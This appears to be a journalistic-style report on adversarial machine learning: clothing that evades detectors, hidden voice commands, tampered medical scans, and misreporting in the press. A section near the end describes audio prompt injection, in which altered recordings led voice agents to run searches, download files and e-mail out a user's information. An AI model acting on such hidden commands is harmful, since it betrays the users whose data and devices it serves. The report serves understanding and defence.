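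Meanwhile, Swearingen was raising money on Kickstarter for clothing, including a T-shirt, a hoodie and a neck gaiter. By 4 September, 1,138 people had pledged $194,103 against a goal of $5,000. The car test is little evidence of whether the clothing works, because detecting a person is a different task from detecting a vehicle. The title of his talk that August at Black Hat, another security conference, was a question about whether a pattern on clothing could fool facial recognition. In an interview for Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*, he discussed why person detection and facial recognition are different problems, a distinction Harvey had been trying to explain for years.

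### A shirt for a square in Berlin

The artist Simon Weckert made a brightly patterned shirt, Digital Camouflage, in response to a trial of AI video surveillance at Kottbusser Tor, a busy square in Berlin. He developed the pattern by repeatedly testing candidates on a detector and adjusting them until its confidence scores fell sharply. In his demonstrations, the object detector YOLO drew boxes labelled "person" around other people in the scene but not around the wearer.

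Dezeen's *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance* opens by describing a shirt that "cannot be detected using AI video systems" and mentions only near the end that Weckert tested it on YOLO. Edwards (2026) was more careful in *Artist creates camouflage shirt that's specially designed to fool AI surveillance cameras*, reporting in November that the effect depends on the model, distance, angle and lighting. Weckert does not claim that the shirt defeats the system in Berlin, which isn't available for independent testing.

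The shirt was made in response to one system but tested on another. That would be a serious flaw in a security product, but it matters less in a work of art about surveillance. It also illustrates a problem with the trial, since the people being filmed can't find out how well the software works or when it fails.

### Protest or protection

Much of the case for this work is that it shows how surveillance software can fail, whether or not the clothes hide anyone. Harvey describes CV Dazzle as proof that a face can be visible to people and invisible to a machine, which made it harder to present face detection as infallible. In 2021 the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against harmful uses of AI, held a workshop called "Drag Vs AI", where people tried to defeat face recognition with exaggerated makeup. Participants could see for themselves how the software fails, even if they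 would never dress that way in public.

Some academics object that camouflage is too individualistic a response to mass surveillance. Harvey replies that personal experiments can lead to collective action, and that people need both legal and technical tools. According to the Mozilla Foundation, critics think such fashion is better at raising awareness than at bringing about change, partly because it does nothing about data collected online. Many supporters also value it mainly for raising awareness.

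Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) argue in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* that improving the security of a machine-learning system can help to suppress dissent, even if the engineers never intended that. Security researchers usually assume that the "attacker" who interferes with a system is the villain, but employers, landlords and police often impose face recognition on people who cannot refuse it. Because the software can't distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, a defence that makes it more robust works equally well against both.

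The paper describes an imagined arms race between protesters and the state. Protesters cover their faces, so the state adopts software that can recognise partly hidden faces. The protesters turn to adversarial clothing and then to printed eyeglasses, and the state strengthens its software again. Eventually the state gives up on faces and identifies people by their irises or the way they walk, which is even more invasive. The paper recommends that companies refuse to help customers strengthen systems against protesters, although it admits that voluntary rules have done little to stop governments from abusing spyware.

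The paper acknowledges that its scenario may seem far-fetched. The weakest step is that clothing lets protesters "completely evade" face recognition, since most of the garments tested so far target person detectors and work only some of the time. But the arms race may not need that step. The software that defeated Mozilla's garments relied on body position, and Flock's cameras use details such as wheels and heat as well as a car's general shape. Developers have reason to add such signals anyway, because they also help with bad light and partly hidden objects. Florida responded to plate stickers with legal rather than technical measures, which the scenario doesn't include.

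Albert and colleagues discuss another use of adversarial examples that may be more practical. A photographer could digitally alter pictures of a protest before posting them, so that software has more trouble identifying the people in them. The changes would still have to work against whatever software someone later uses.

Bruce Schneier, a security expert who co-wrote the politics paper, worries in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) that such clothes are mostly "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without protecting them. He argues that nobody should trust them without serious testing, and that even a tested design could fail when the software changes. He also quotes the opposing view that imperfect designs are still "a visible sign of resistance". These positions are compatible if buyers know the designs' limits, but he fears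 that some will "mistakenly rely on this stuff".

CV Dazzle's history supports him, since its designs remained popular after their target had gone out of use. A mistake could also have serious consequences. Someone who would otherwise avoid a protest, or wear an ordinary mask to one, might go in a patterned hoodie that doesn't work on the cameras there and is easy for people to remember. Even if a pattern works on the day, the wearer is still in the recording, which someone could search later with a different detector.

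The clothes are hard to test properly because police forces and companies rarely let outsiders experiment on their systems, and sellers have reasons for secrecy. According to Fast Company (2026), Swearingen keeps his most effective patterns off the internet so that camera operators can't train their models on them. That may help the patterns stay effective longer, but it also keeps independent researchers from checking them before people buy the clothes.

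## Hidden voice commands and smart speakers

A hidden voice command is meant to make a voice assistant carry out an instruction that people nearby don't notice. A New York Times story made such commands widely known in May 2018, but it combined experiments with very different methods and limits.

In *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016), Carlini and colleagues garbled spoken commands so that people had trouble understanding them but speech-recognition software still could. In *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), Carlini and Wagner slightly changed ordinary recordings so that software transcribed them as a different sentence. Two other teams sent microphones commands that people couldn't hear. Zhang and colleagues used ultrasound in *DolphinAttack* (2017), and Sugawara and colleagues used a laser in *Light Commands* (2020).

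| Method | Target | Distance | Success rate | What people could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled speech, black-box | Google's recogniser on two phones | About 3 m, through the air | "OK Google" 95%, "turn on airplane mode" 45%, "call 911" 40% | A loud noise; listeners understood 22%, 24% and 94% of the commands |
| Garbled speech, white-box | CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser | 0.5 m, through the air | 82 of 100 plays | A noise; listeners understood 1 of 377 |
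| Altered recording, white-box | DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open-source recogniser | None (the software received the file directly) | 100%, but it failed through the air | Very little, according to the researchers, who reported no listening test |
| Ultrasound | 16 models of phone, speaker, computer and car | 2 to 175 cm, through the air | Worked on nearly all; on an Apple Watch, "turn on airplane mode" worked 100% of the time with office noise and 30% with street noise | No sound from the attack, but the device's screen or spoken reply |
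| Laser | 17 devices | From 5 m for some phones to 110 m for two speakers | Worked on all; on a Google Home Mini, 39 of 40 commands at 20 m and none at 27 m | A spot of light, the device's indicator lights and its spoken reply |

### Garbled speech

A speech recogniser typically cuts sound into slices of about 20 milliseconds and summarises the main frequencies in each as a short list of numbers. Carlini and colleagues calculated these numbers for a spoken command and turned them back into sound, which removes much of what people use to understand speech. They tested the result on Google's recogniser and adjusted it until the software accepted a version that they themselves found hard to understand. Their method improved on an earlier black-box attack described in *Cocaine Noodles*, by Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues.

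The sounds were loud, measuring about 88 decibels at the phone, 15 decibels above the background noise in the main test. The researchers tested whether paid listeners could understand the words, not whether anyone would notice the noise. The garbled "call 911" failed even this test, as listeners understood it more often than the clear version (94% against 87%). The researchers had thought it was unintelligible, and later suggested that the phrase may be too familiar to Americans.

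The white-box attack on Sphinx hid the words much better. When the researchers put a garbled command between two clearly spoken phrases, only 24% of listeners tried to transcribe it. But the 82% success rate is for one command in a room with almost no background noise. Making that command took 32 hours, because the software repeatedly played its attempts through a loudspeaker and corrected for the distortion. In *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019), Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues noted that hidden commands often depended on one known model and on particular microphones and speakers, and they tried to remove those limits.

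### A different sentence in the same recording

Carlini and Wagner's experiment is the closest in sound to the panda and the ostriches. For a recording *x* and a chosen sentence *t*, they looked for the change δ that minimises

dB*ₓ*(δ) + *c* · ℓ(*x* + δ, *t*)

The first term is the loudness of the change relative to the recording. The second is the loss for the chosen sentence, and *c* sets the balance between them, as in Szegedy and colleagues' formula for images. In practice, Carlini and Wagner used a slightly different version that was easier to solve. They took 100 recordings and gave each one ten wrong sentences as targets. An attempt succeeded only if DeepSpeech's output matched the target exactly, including spelling, and every attempt succeeded.

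The average change was 31 decibels quieter than the recording, so its peak was about 1/35 as high. The researchers compare this to the difference between background noise in a quiet room and a person talking. In the abstract, they call the altered recording "over 99.9% similar" to the original, which probably refers to energy, since 1/35 squared is about 0.08%. To make DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as speech, they needed a louder change, with a peak about a tenth as high as the music's.

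The one-step method behind the panda example could cause some errors in a speech transcription, but it could not produce a chosen sentence. Carlini and Wagner took this as preliminary evidence that Goodfellow's explanation, that networks are too linear, does not apply to speech recognition.

Carlini and Wagner had complete access to DeepSpeech and gave it the altered file directly. When they played the recordings through a speaker, the attack failed, and they wrote that the recordings "present a limited real-world threat". Adding even faint random noise to a recording stopped DeepSpeech from transcribing it as the chosen sentence. They could make versions that survived artificial noise or MP3 compression, but these required changes that were 10 to 15 decibels louder. They expected others to make such recordings work when played aloud, and another team reported doing so with songs later that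 year.

### Ultrasound, lasers and the microphone

People can't hear sounds above about 20 kilohertz, and a voice assistant's microphone isn't supposed to record them. DolphinAttack works because real microphones distort sound slightly. Zhang and colleagues describe the distortion as

output = *A* · *s* + *B* · *s*²

where *s* is the incoming sound and *A* and *B* are constants. The attacker sends an ultrasonic tone whose strength follows a spoken command *m*, so *s* = (1 + *m*) · cos(ω*t*), with ω setting the pitch of the tone. Squaring this gives

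*s*² = (½ + *m* + ½*m*²) · (1 + cos(2ω*t*))

Multiplying the *m* in the first bracket by the 1 in the second gives the command at its ordinary pitch. The device's filter then removes the remaining ultrasound and leaves the command.

These ultrasonic attacks had a short range. In *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), Song and Mittal's attack worked on an Android phone at 3 metres in every attempt and on an Amazon Echo at 2 metres in 80% of attempts. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) reports a range of 7.6 metres for a later system with many ultrasonic speakers. Raising the power doesn't easily extend the range, because the attacker's loudspeaker distorts the signal and makes part of the command audible.

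Sugawara and colleagues found that the small microphones in phones and smart speakers respond to a laser as if it were sound. The light affects both the microphone's chip and its vibrating membrane. If the laser's brightness follows the sound wave of a recorded command, the microphone produces nearly the same electrical signal as it would for speech. The team sent commands to a Google Home from a bell tower 75 metres away, through a closed double-glazed window, using no more power than a laser pointer. They had to aim precisely, with a telephoto lens and a telescope.

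Neither attack uses an adversarial example. Both exploit a flaw in the hardware, which turns an inaudible signal into an ordinary spoken command before any model is involved. The speech recogniser is therefore correct to transcribe that command, and a person who played back the microphone's recording would hear it too. Zhang and colleagues wrote that their attack depends heavily on the audio hardware "rather than the speech recognition systems", and they found that an iPhone 6 Plus resisted it well.

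The remedies also differ. A manufacturer can use a microphone that rejects ultrasound, shield it from light, or check whether several microphones picked up the same command, since a laser usually hits only one. A more accurate recogniser might make the attack easier. But the software also affects the attack's range. With the same microphone, a Facebook Portal needed six times as much laser power to respond to "Hey Portal" as to "Alexa".

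### The story of May 2018

The Times reporter, Craig Smith, described commands "undetectable to the human ear" that researchers had sent to Siri, Alexa and Google's Assistant. That was true of the ultrasonic commands but not of the garbled speech. In the version Business Standard reprinted as *Alexa & Siri can hear this command. You can't* (2018), he wrote of Carlini and Wagner's new paper that while a person hears an orchestra, an Echo might hear an instruction to add something to a shopping list. Carlini and Wagner had not tested an Echo, and their recordings did not work when played aloud. A shorter reprint, SBS's *Alexa and Siri can hear this hidden command. You can't*, names DeepSpeech as the software they tested, but neither reprint mentions that the recordings failed when played aloud.

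Smith also compared the commands to stickers on road signs that make a self-driving car swerve or speed up, although the stop-sign experiments published by then had tested classifiers and detectors, not a car's driving software. Smith was more careful about the danger to the public, and reported that Carlini said there was no evidence of anyone using the techniques outside the lab. In an excerpt on the Advertising Research Foundation's website, Carlini says he wanted to show the attacks were possible, hoping others would fix the problem.

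The companies' replies were mostly general. Amazon said it had taken steps to make the Echo secure but didn't disclose them. Google said its Assistant had features to mitigate such commands. According to SBS's reprint, both companies' assistants could block certain commands unless they recognised the user's voice. Apple was more specific. It said its HomePod speaker was designed not to unlock doors by voice, and that users had to unlock an iPhone before Siri would open apps or give access to sensitive data.

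Laser experiments by Sugawara and colleagues later showed that voice recognition did little to protect smart speakers. It was off by default on these devices. Google and Amazon speakers blocked purchases requested in an unfamiliar voice but still accepted commands to unlock doors. Phones checked for the owner's voice only in the wake phrase, and the team found a synthetic voice that passed this check on all four phones and tablets they tried.

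Other outlets also confused details of the experiments. Android Police (2018) reported that the 2016 team had sent commands to devices like Google Home and Amazon Echo, but the team had tested phones and a computer. A VentureBeat report quoted in Slashdot's *Siri, Alexa, and Google Assistant Can Be Controlled By Inaudible Commands* described "subsonic commands" hidden in music, videos or white noise. None of these experiments used subsonic sound, which is too low-pitched for people to hear. Privacy International's *Inaudible sounds can activate AI assistants*, an entry in the campaign group's list of examples, dates the demonstrations to May 2018, the month of the article, but the ultrasound tests were from 2017.

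Coverage of single experiments was often better. *Alexa and Siri are vulnerable to 'silent,' nefarious commands* (2017) called DolphinAttack scary but reported that its range was only five or six feet. However, HotHardware's article on the laser attack, *Researchers Hack Echo, Google Home, HomePod Speakers With Cheap Lasers*, names Apple's HomePod, which is not among the devices that Sugawara and colleagues list.

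### Commands that everyone could hear

Ordinary speech on television had already been setting off smart speakers by accident for months when Burger King did it on purpose in April 2017, according to MacRumors (2017). An actor in a 15-second commercial said "OK Google, what is the Whopper burger?", and Google Home speakers in viewers' homes began reading out the Wikipedia article. South Carolina Public Radio's *OK Google, Burger King Hijacked Your Speakers ... And Failed Pretty Quickly* (2017) describes how people soon edited the article, which for a while listed cyanide and a "medium-sized child" among the ingredients. Google blocked the clip within hours, but Digiday reported that Burger King then aired a revised version that set the speakers off again. That September, an episode of the cartoon *South Park* made Amazon Echo speakers add items to viewers' shopping lists and set alarms, according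 to *Amazon Echo Owners Were Pranked by South Park* (Pullen, 2017).

Both stunts deliberately sent commands to other people's devices in ordinary use, and they reached far more homes than any experiment. They needed no adversarial example, because the speakers recognised the words correctly and carried out commands from anyone. Morris (2018), in *Undetectable Commands for Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa Raise Serious Security Risks*, listed both stunts alongside the hidden commands as companies "taking advantage of weaknesses in the devices". The comparison is fair if the weakness is that the devices didn't check who was speaking, but better speech recognition would not have stopped either stunt.

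### Why no sound became the panda

Any explanation is partly guesswork, but sound is clearly harder to reproduce than images. A newspaper or slide can show two pandas and their labels at a glance, while a listener has to play two recordings in turn and then read the software's transcriptions. An ultrasonic command is even harder to demonstrate, because the audience hears nothing and sees only a phone responding.

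Captions help the panda demonstration but spoil demonstrations that use garbled speech. On the website for their 2019 paper, Abdullah and colleagues withhold the text of a sample command because listeners can understand the audio once they know the words. Without the text, listeners hear only an unpleasant noise. The Next Web (2017) introduced one of the 2016 recordings by assuring readers that it did not come from a horror film.

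The altered recordings avoid this problem and would probably have been the best counterpart to the panda. SBS's reprint describes a clear example, though in print it is only two sentences: a speaker says "Without the data set, the article is useless" and DeepSpeech transcribes it as "OK, Google, browse to evil.com".

### Models that take speech directly

The voice assistants of 2018 generally turned speech into text before acting on it. Many newer models process sound directly, and some can search the web or send e-mail. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025), Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues designed noises of two or four seconds that made the open model Qwen2-Audio output phrases such as "Hey Qwen, delete my calendar events". The model produced the exact phrase in all ten attempts at each of 12 settings.

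The attack was white-box, and these tests checked only the model's text, not whether an assistant deleted anything. The researchers acknowledged leaving out wake-word detection and password checks. They also reported that the attack worked over the air once they allowed for time shifts, background noise and microphone distortion. A second attack, meant only to disrupt transcription, had a weaker effect at its quieter setting, causing about 28 word errors per 100 words, compared with 21 for random noise of similar strength.

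Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, studied a more practical situation, in which a user gives an assistant a recording, perhaps of a meeting, without knowing that someone else has altered it. The attacker can't see or change the user's request. This is a *prompt injection*, in which an outsider plants an instruction in material that a model processes, whereas in a jailbreak the user is usually trying to get around the model's restrictions. The researchers optimised each recording over many possible requests and made the change resemble a room's natural echo.

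The attack worked on all 13 models the researchers tested, with average success rates of 79% to 96% for requests it had not been optimised on. It required full knowledge of a model, but companies often release models closely related to those in their products. Using recordings made on their own computers, the researchers got commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft to run searches, download files and e-mail out a user's information.

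Chen and colleagues distinguish their attack from conventional audio adversarial examples because it steers a whole response rather than causing a wrong label or transcription. This report uses a broader definition that includes their attack, and their method builds directly on the earlier work. Carlini and Wagner's main limitation also matters less for this attack, because an altered recording that fails when played aloud can still work if a user uploads the file.

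Attacks through the air are also becoming harder to notice. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) describes hidden instructions laid over a user's speech and the sounds of the room, so that people hear only harmless noise. According to the paper, instructions read by an ordinary synthetic voice are easy to notice and work poorly in noisy places.

All of these are demonstrations, and there seems to be no recorded incident of someone using a hidden command against a real user. Carlini knew of none in 2018, and Sugawara and colleagues write on their project's website that they have seen no sign of malicious use of lasers. A successful attack might go unnoticed, but it could still leave a trace. The laser team checked its results on speakers without screens by reading the log of transcribed commands in the owner's account.

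## Altered medical images and health policy

Diagnostic software usually receives a medical image as a file, so an attacker who can edit the file doesn't have to deal with printing, camera angles or loudspeakers. This makes a digital attack like the panda's more plausible in a clinic than on a road. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), published in *Science* in March 2019, includes a medical version of the panda picture. On the left is a harmless mole that a classifier labels benign with more than 99% confidence. In the middle is what looks like random noise, and on the right is a seemingly identical mole that the classifier labels malignant with 100% confidence. In *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), Finlayson, the lead author, said that the panda figure had inspired the design and apologised that the article didn't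 credit it.

### Eyes, lungs and skin

The mole example comes from an earlier technical paper, *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018). Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues used public image collections to build three binary classifiers to detect different conditions: diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and melanoma in close-up photographs of moles. They attacked the classifiers with projected gradient descent, the multi-step version of the method used on the panda image, and with patches like the toaster sticker. The table gives each classifier's accuracy.

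| Images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Mole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Small perturbation, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Small perturbation, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Patch made from an ordinary medical image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |

With two possible answers, an accuracy of 0% means the attack reversed every correct diagnosis. The ordinary patches did much less damage, so the adversarial patches didn't work just by covering part of the image. The researchers judged the small perturbations invisible but didn't test whether doctors could see them.

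The black-box results depend on the generous assumption that an attacker knows the target model's architecture. The researchers designed those attacks against a second model, which they had trained separately but with the same architecture. They argued that a real attacker could often guess the architecture, because nearly all the most successful medical classifiers of the time adapted one of a few well-known networks. That is plausible, but they didn't test attacks based on a wrong guess or attacks on a commercial product.

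### A motive for insiders

The attackers who most worried Finlayson and his co-authors were doctors, insurers and drug companies, who handle medical data legitimately and can profit from a particular answer. Their argument about American health insurance runs roughly as follows:

1. Large payments depend on diagnoses. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on health care in 2016, and insurers often pay according to codes that record a patient's diagnoses and treatments.
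2. Some doctors and hospitals already shape these records to earn more. In "upcoding", they bill for a more expensive service than the one they performed.
3. Insurers check claims with software, which increasingly uses machine learning.
4. Insurers will also start to demand images as proof and check them with classifiers.
5. They will confirm that each image belongs to the right patient, which stops a fraudster from sending in somebody else's melanoma. A perturbed image passes this check because it is still the patient's own.

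A dishonest dermatologist could then perturb photographs of harmless moles and get paid for removing them.

The evidence for the first three steps is good. The 2018 paper cites a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. The case supports the claim about motive, but it also shows that such fraud didn't require an adversarial example. The fourth step was a prediction. Finlayson wrote in 2019 that he could find no insurer or regulator using image classifiers for approvals, and he explicitly described attacks on imaging systems as hypothetical.

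If insurers adopted such classifiers, the clinic would have the best opportunity to cheat, since it takes the photograph and sends the file. It would still need a copy of the insurer's model or a good substitute. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues suggest that imaging equipment could store a *hash*, a short code computed from the file, at the moment of capture. If someone edited the file later, its hash would no longer match the stored one. Hashing wouldn't stop a doctor from choosing a favourable camera angle or from sticking an adversarial patch on the lens, a possibility the 2018 paper raises.

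A perturbation also has to get past anyone who looks at the image. Ordinarily, a doctor may notice that the software has called a healthy-looking scan diseased. In the billing scenario, the doctor is committing the fraud, and the insurer may have no one checking the images. An auditor could catch obvious cases, so the researchers expect cheats to pick borderline moles, on which even specialists disagree. But for a borderline mole, a doctor could instead take several photographs and submit the most alarming one. Finlayson thought many doctors would be comfortable doing that but would hesitate to send a fake image. The *Science* article calls the deliberate use of adversarial noise overt fraud, so a doctor who used it would take a serious legal risk. The doctor would also need technical skill.

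Changing the billing code is easier still, because it doesn't require altering an image or knowing anything about gradients. One real example in the article is advice on the Endocrine Society's website not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers are likely to reject that combination. The society recommended billing instead for the specific conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. It is debatable whether this is an adversarial example. The doctor chooses the input to get a particular answer from the software, but the patient really has those conditions, so approval may be the right answer.

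The argument is therefore much stronger for billing records than for the mole picture that illustrated it. Finlayson said the shift from images to billing claims between the two papers was deliberate. When asked whether adversarial attacks were the biggest concern about machine learning in health care, he answered "Nowhere close!" and named other problems, including models that work badly on new groups of patients. He also thought people were unlikely to use the attacks to hurt patients, since pacemaker hacks had existed for more than a decade and few people seemed motivated to carry them out.

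The article reported that nobody had yet found a cutting-edge adversarial attack in health care. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), the Harvard research centre where two of the article's authors worked, also wrote that adversarial examples had yet to make a significant impact "in the wild".

### Tumours that radiologists saw

Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, added convincing tumours to CT scans of lungs and removed real ones, so that both people and software would get the diagnosis wrong. A small perturbation, by contrast, leaves a healthy scan looking healthy to a radiologist.

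They used a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one network makes fake images while a second learns to tell them from real ones. This contest improves the fakes, and "adversarial" refers to it rather than to an attack. Their software cuts a small cube out of the scan, blanks its centre, and uses the trained network to fill the gap with a tumour or healthy tissue that fits the surroundings. It then adds noise to hide any blurring and pastes the cube back.

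Three radiologists read 80 scans without knowing that the researchers had altered 60 of them. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of their readings of scans with added tumours. For scans with tumours removed, the paper's introduction reports that they judged 94% of patients healthy, although the figure calculated from its results table is 90%. A prize-winning cancer-screening model did about as badly. The researchers then explained the attack and gave the radiologists 20 more scans, half of them altered. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added tumours and 87% of those with tumours removed. A cruder attack, which automatically pasted in a saved tumour, failed. One radiologist identified all ten of these fakes, but also called three of ten genuine scans fake.

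The researchers tested a hospital's security, with its permission, to find out whether an attacker could reach the scans. One night they waited for the cleaners to open the doors, then took 30 seconds to hide a small computer between the CT scanner and the hospital network. They intercepted an unencrypted scan of a medical dummy.

Mirsky and colleagues describe their method as an effective adversarial machine-learning attack, but the main problem is that scans can be falsified, rather than any weakness in the model. As with the laser voice commands, the software correctly interprets a falsified signal. A more robust classifier would still report the added tumour, because the altered scan does show one. The researchers recommend encrypting the hospital's network traffic and having the scanner digitally sign each file, so that viewing software can detect later changes. The standard file format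 already allows signatures, but the researchers had not seen a hospital imaging system use them. Signatures would also expose invisible perturbations added after the scan.

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, tried similar tampering on mammograms. They trained a classifier to detect breast cancer and used GANs to add or remove cancerous tissue. The alterations changed 69.1% of the model's correct diagnoses. Removing cancer changed the diagnosis for 42 of 44 images, and adding it did so for 209 of 319. But the model had already missed 30 of the 74 cancers in the unaltered test images, so its errors would have been a serious problem even without an attacker.

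Five breast-imaging specialists then looked at 436 images, half of them altered, and judged whether each was real. (The researchers didn't ask for a diagnosis, so the results aren't directly comparable with those of Mirsky and colleagues.) The specialists spotted between 29% and 71% of the fakes. After they studied 100 real images beside their altered versions, two improved and two stayed about the same. The least experienced got worse, falling from 44% to 27%.

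Zhou and colleagues still considered such training worthwhile, and thought hospitals might tolerate the false alarms. Whether they would depends on how rare fakes are. The specialist who spotted 71% of the fakes also recognised 94% of the real images. In a set of 10,000 images with one fake, this specialist would wrongly flag about 600 real images and have a 29% chance of missing the fake. Checking a digital signature would be much more practical.

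Zhou and colleagues also point out that an expert may easily catch a panda-style attack on a medical image, because the software's wrong answer doesn't match what the image plainly shows. This is an argument against worrying too much about such attacks in medicine.

### The panda in medical journals

Doctors could also see the original panda figure in their own literature. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, reprints it with both confidence percentages and accurately describes the noise as "carefully constructed" in the caption.

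*Stratification by Tumor Grade Groups in a Holistic Evaluation of Machine Learning*, a 2021 paper on brain-tumour imaging, is less careful. It uses the panda example to introduce a test of how data quality and "batch effects" (differences between sets of scans) might affect a model. The test uses the fast gradient sign method, which looks for especially damaging changes that a poor scanner is unlikely to produce. A model could therefore fail the test and still perform well on poor scans.

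Medical reviews also repeated the argument about money. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, written for radiology practice, connects adversarial examples with decisions about reimbursement and insurance. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a review for eye specialists, summarises the 2018 paper at length but misstates one of its warnings. Finlayson and colleagues had predicted that developers would probably publish their models' architectures for transparency, which would help attackers. The review presents this as a recommendation: "Models should be made public to provide transparency and enable more targeted attacks."

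### Newspapers and a patient-safety agency

Craig Smith, who had reported on hidden voice commands the year before, covered the *Science* article for The New York Times with Cade Metz. Metz and Smith (2019) opened with a newly approved device that detects diabetic eye disease, then discussed regulators, billing companies and insurers. MIT News quoted their warning about people "bilking the system by subtly changing billing codes", which reflected the article's emphasis.

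The trade publication HealthExec retold the Times story in *Harvard, MIT researchers warn of adversarial attacks in AI*. It repeated the point about insurers and billing companies, but also warned that a hacker "could manipulate code to not flag malignancies". In the researchers' experiments, the attacker changes the image, not the software's code, and the researchers were mainly concerned about insiders seeking money or approval rather than hackers hiding cancer.

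In April 2019, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality published a summary that misstated the article's policy advice. The agency wrote that the authors wanted regulators to assess a device's resilience against such attacks as part of their review, but the article does not propose this. It argues that holding back vulnerable algorithms until they are resilient might do more harm than good, and suggests extending the existing rules for hospital laboratories to cover safeguards such as hashes.

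### The FDA's draft guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later moved towards a review similar to the one the summary described. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit when they seek permission to market a device that uses AI. Much of the draft concerns ordinary errors, such as a model learning to associate melanoma with the rulers in some clinical photographs, or becoming less accurate as the patient population changes.

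The FDA's draft guidance treats adversarial examples as a cybersecurity threat, which it calls "model evasion". The law firm Hunton explains in *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* that this means deceiving a model with specially crafted inputs. Another law firm, Hogan Lovells, lists it in *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* alongside threats such as data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from) and model theft.

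A technical report from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, a standards body, specifically covers cybersecurity and threat modelling for machine-learning devices. The FDA has recognised the report, and the law firm Hogan Lovells says the agency has since asked manufacturers many more cybersecurity questions about AI devices, even ones that don't connect to the internet. The firm's examples are data management, data poisoning and access to personal data, not altered images.

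The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finalising it a priority for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The agency also plans to draft advice on generative AI. That August, it published a discussion paper on generative AI medical devices, asking for comments on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026).

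## How the news told these stories, 2017 to 2019

The turtle's news coverage is the easiest of these demonstrations' to trace, because the students who made it kept a list. labsix's *Press* page has 24 entries for the turtle paper, one of them from MIT's own laboratory. Eight of the headlines contain the word "Google", as in The Guardian's "Shotgun shell: Google's AI thinks this turtle is a rifle". Eleven use "AI" or "artificial intelligence" without naming a company, and the other five use none of these terms. No headline mentions a limit of the attack, such as how often it worked or that it required a complete copy of the model.

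Seventeen of the headlines contain "gun" or "rifle", but none mentions the baseball labelled "espresso". The BBC's headline, "AI image recognition fooled by single pixel change", is about another team's experiment.

### The turtle in four articles

An article has more room than a headline to state conditions. The table compares the paper with four articles: *'Vulnerable' AI tricked into thinking a turtle is a rifle* (Sulleyman, 2017) in The Independent; *There's a glaring mistake in the way AI looks at the world* in Quartz; *That turtle is a gun!* in Digital Trends; and *Why Google's Artificial Intelligence Confused a Turtle for a Rifle* (Vanian, 2017) in Fortune.

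| Source | Model | Access the attacker needs | How often it worked | Why "rifle" | Systems at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues | Standard pretrained Inception v3 | Full access | 82 of 100 photographs | Picked at random | "Real-world systems", but none tested |
| Sulleyman | "Google's AI", then InceptionV3 | Not mentioned | No rate; "a variety of angles" | Not explained | None in particular |
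| Quartz | "Google's object detection AI" | Knowledge of the algorithm's inner workings | "More than 90%", then "nearly 100%" | Not explained | Face recognition, self-driving cars, airport security |
| Digital Trends | "Google image recognition algorithms" | Not mentioned | No rate; "regardless of the angle" | Picked at random | Security screening, self-driving cars |
| Vanian | "Google's software" | Not mentioned | No rate | Not explained | Airport scanners, home security cameras |

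Quartz was the only one of the four to explain that the attacker had to know how the model worked, which is probably the attack's most important limit. But it overstated the success rates. It gave "nearly 100%" for the printed objects, though the classifier labelled one of them, the baseball, "espresso" in only 59 of 100 photographs. The attack's average on flat images was 96.4%, so someone may have mixed up the two tests.

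Sulleyman's phrase "a variety of angles" was more accurate than the students' own description. But he also wrote that they had fooled the classifier with "a real baseball", when they had used a printed one with an altered surface. Vanian wrongly described the turtle as an altered photograph that the team later turned into an object. The method was meant for 3D objects, and the software designed the turtle's pattern for one from the start.

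The small blog Geeks Are Sexy (2017) gave the most accurate account of the numbers. It reported that the system labelled the turtle a rifle 82% of the time, a turtle 2% of the time and something else 16% of the time. It also gave the figures for the baseball.

### How Inception v3 became "Google's AI"

Athalye and colleagues described their target as the standard pretrained Inception v3 that comes with TensorFlow, which anyone could download. In their blog post of 31 October 2017, labsix called it "Google's InceptionV3 image classifier", which was also accurate because Google had developed it. Boing Boing reprinted that sentence with the model's name intact, but left the name out of its headline, *Google's AI thinks this turtle is a rifle* (2017). Of the eight headlines containing "Google", only Hackaday's *Google's Inception Sees This Turtle as a Gun* (2017) names the model.

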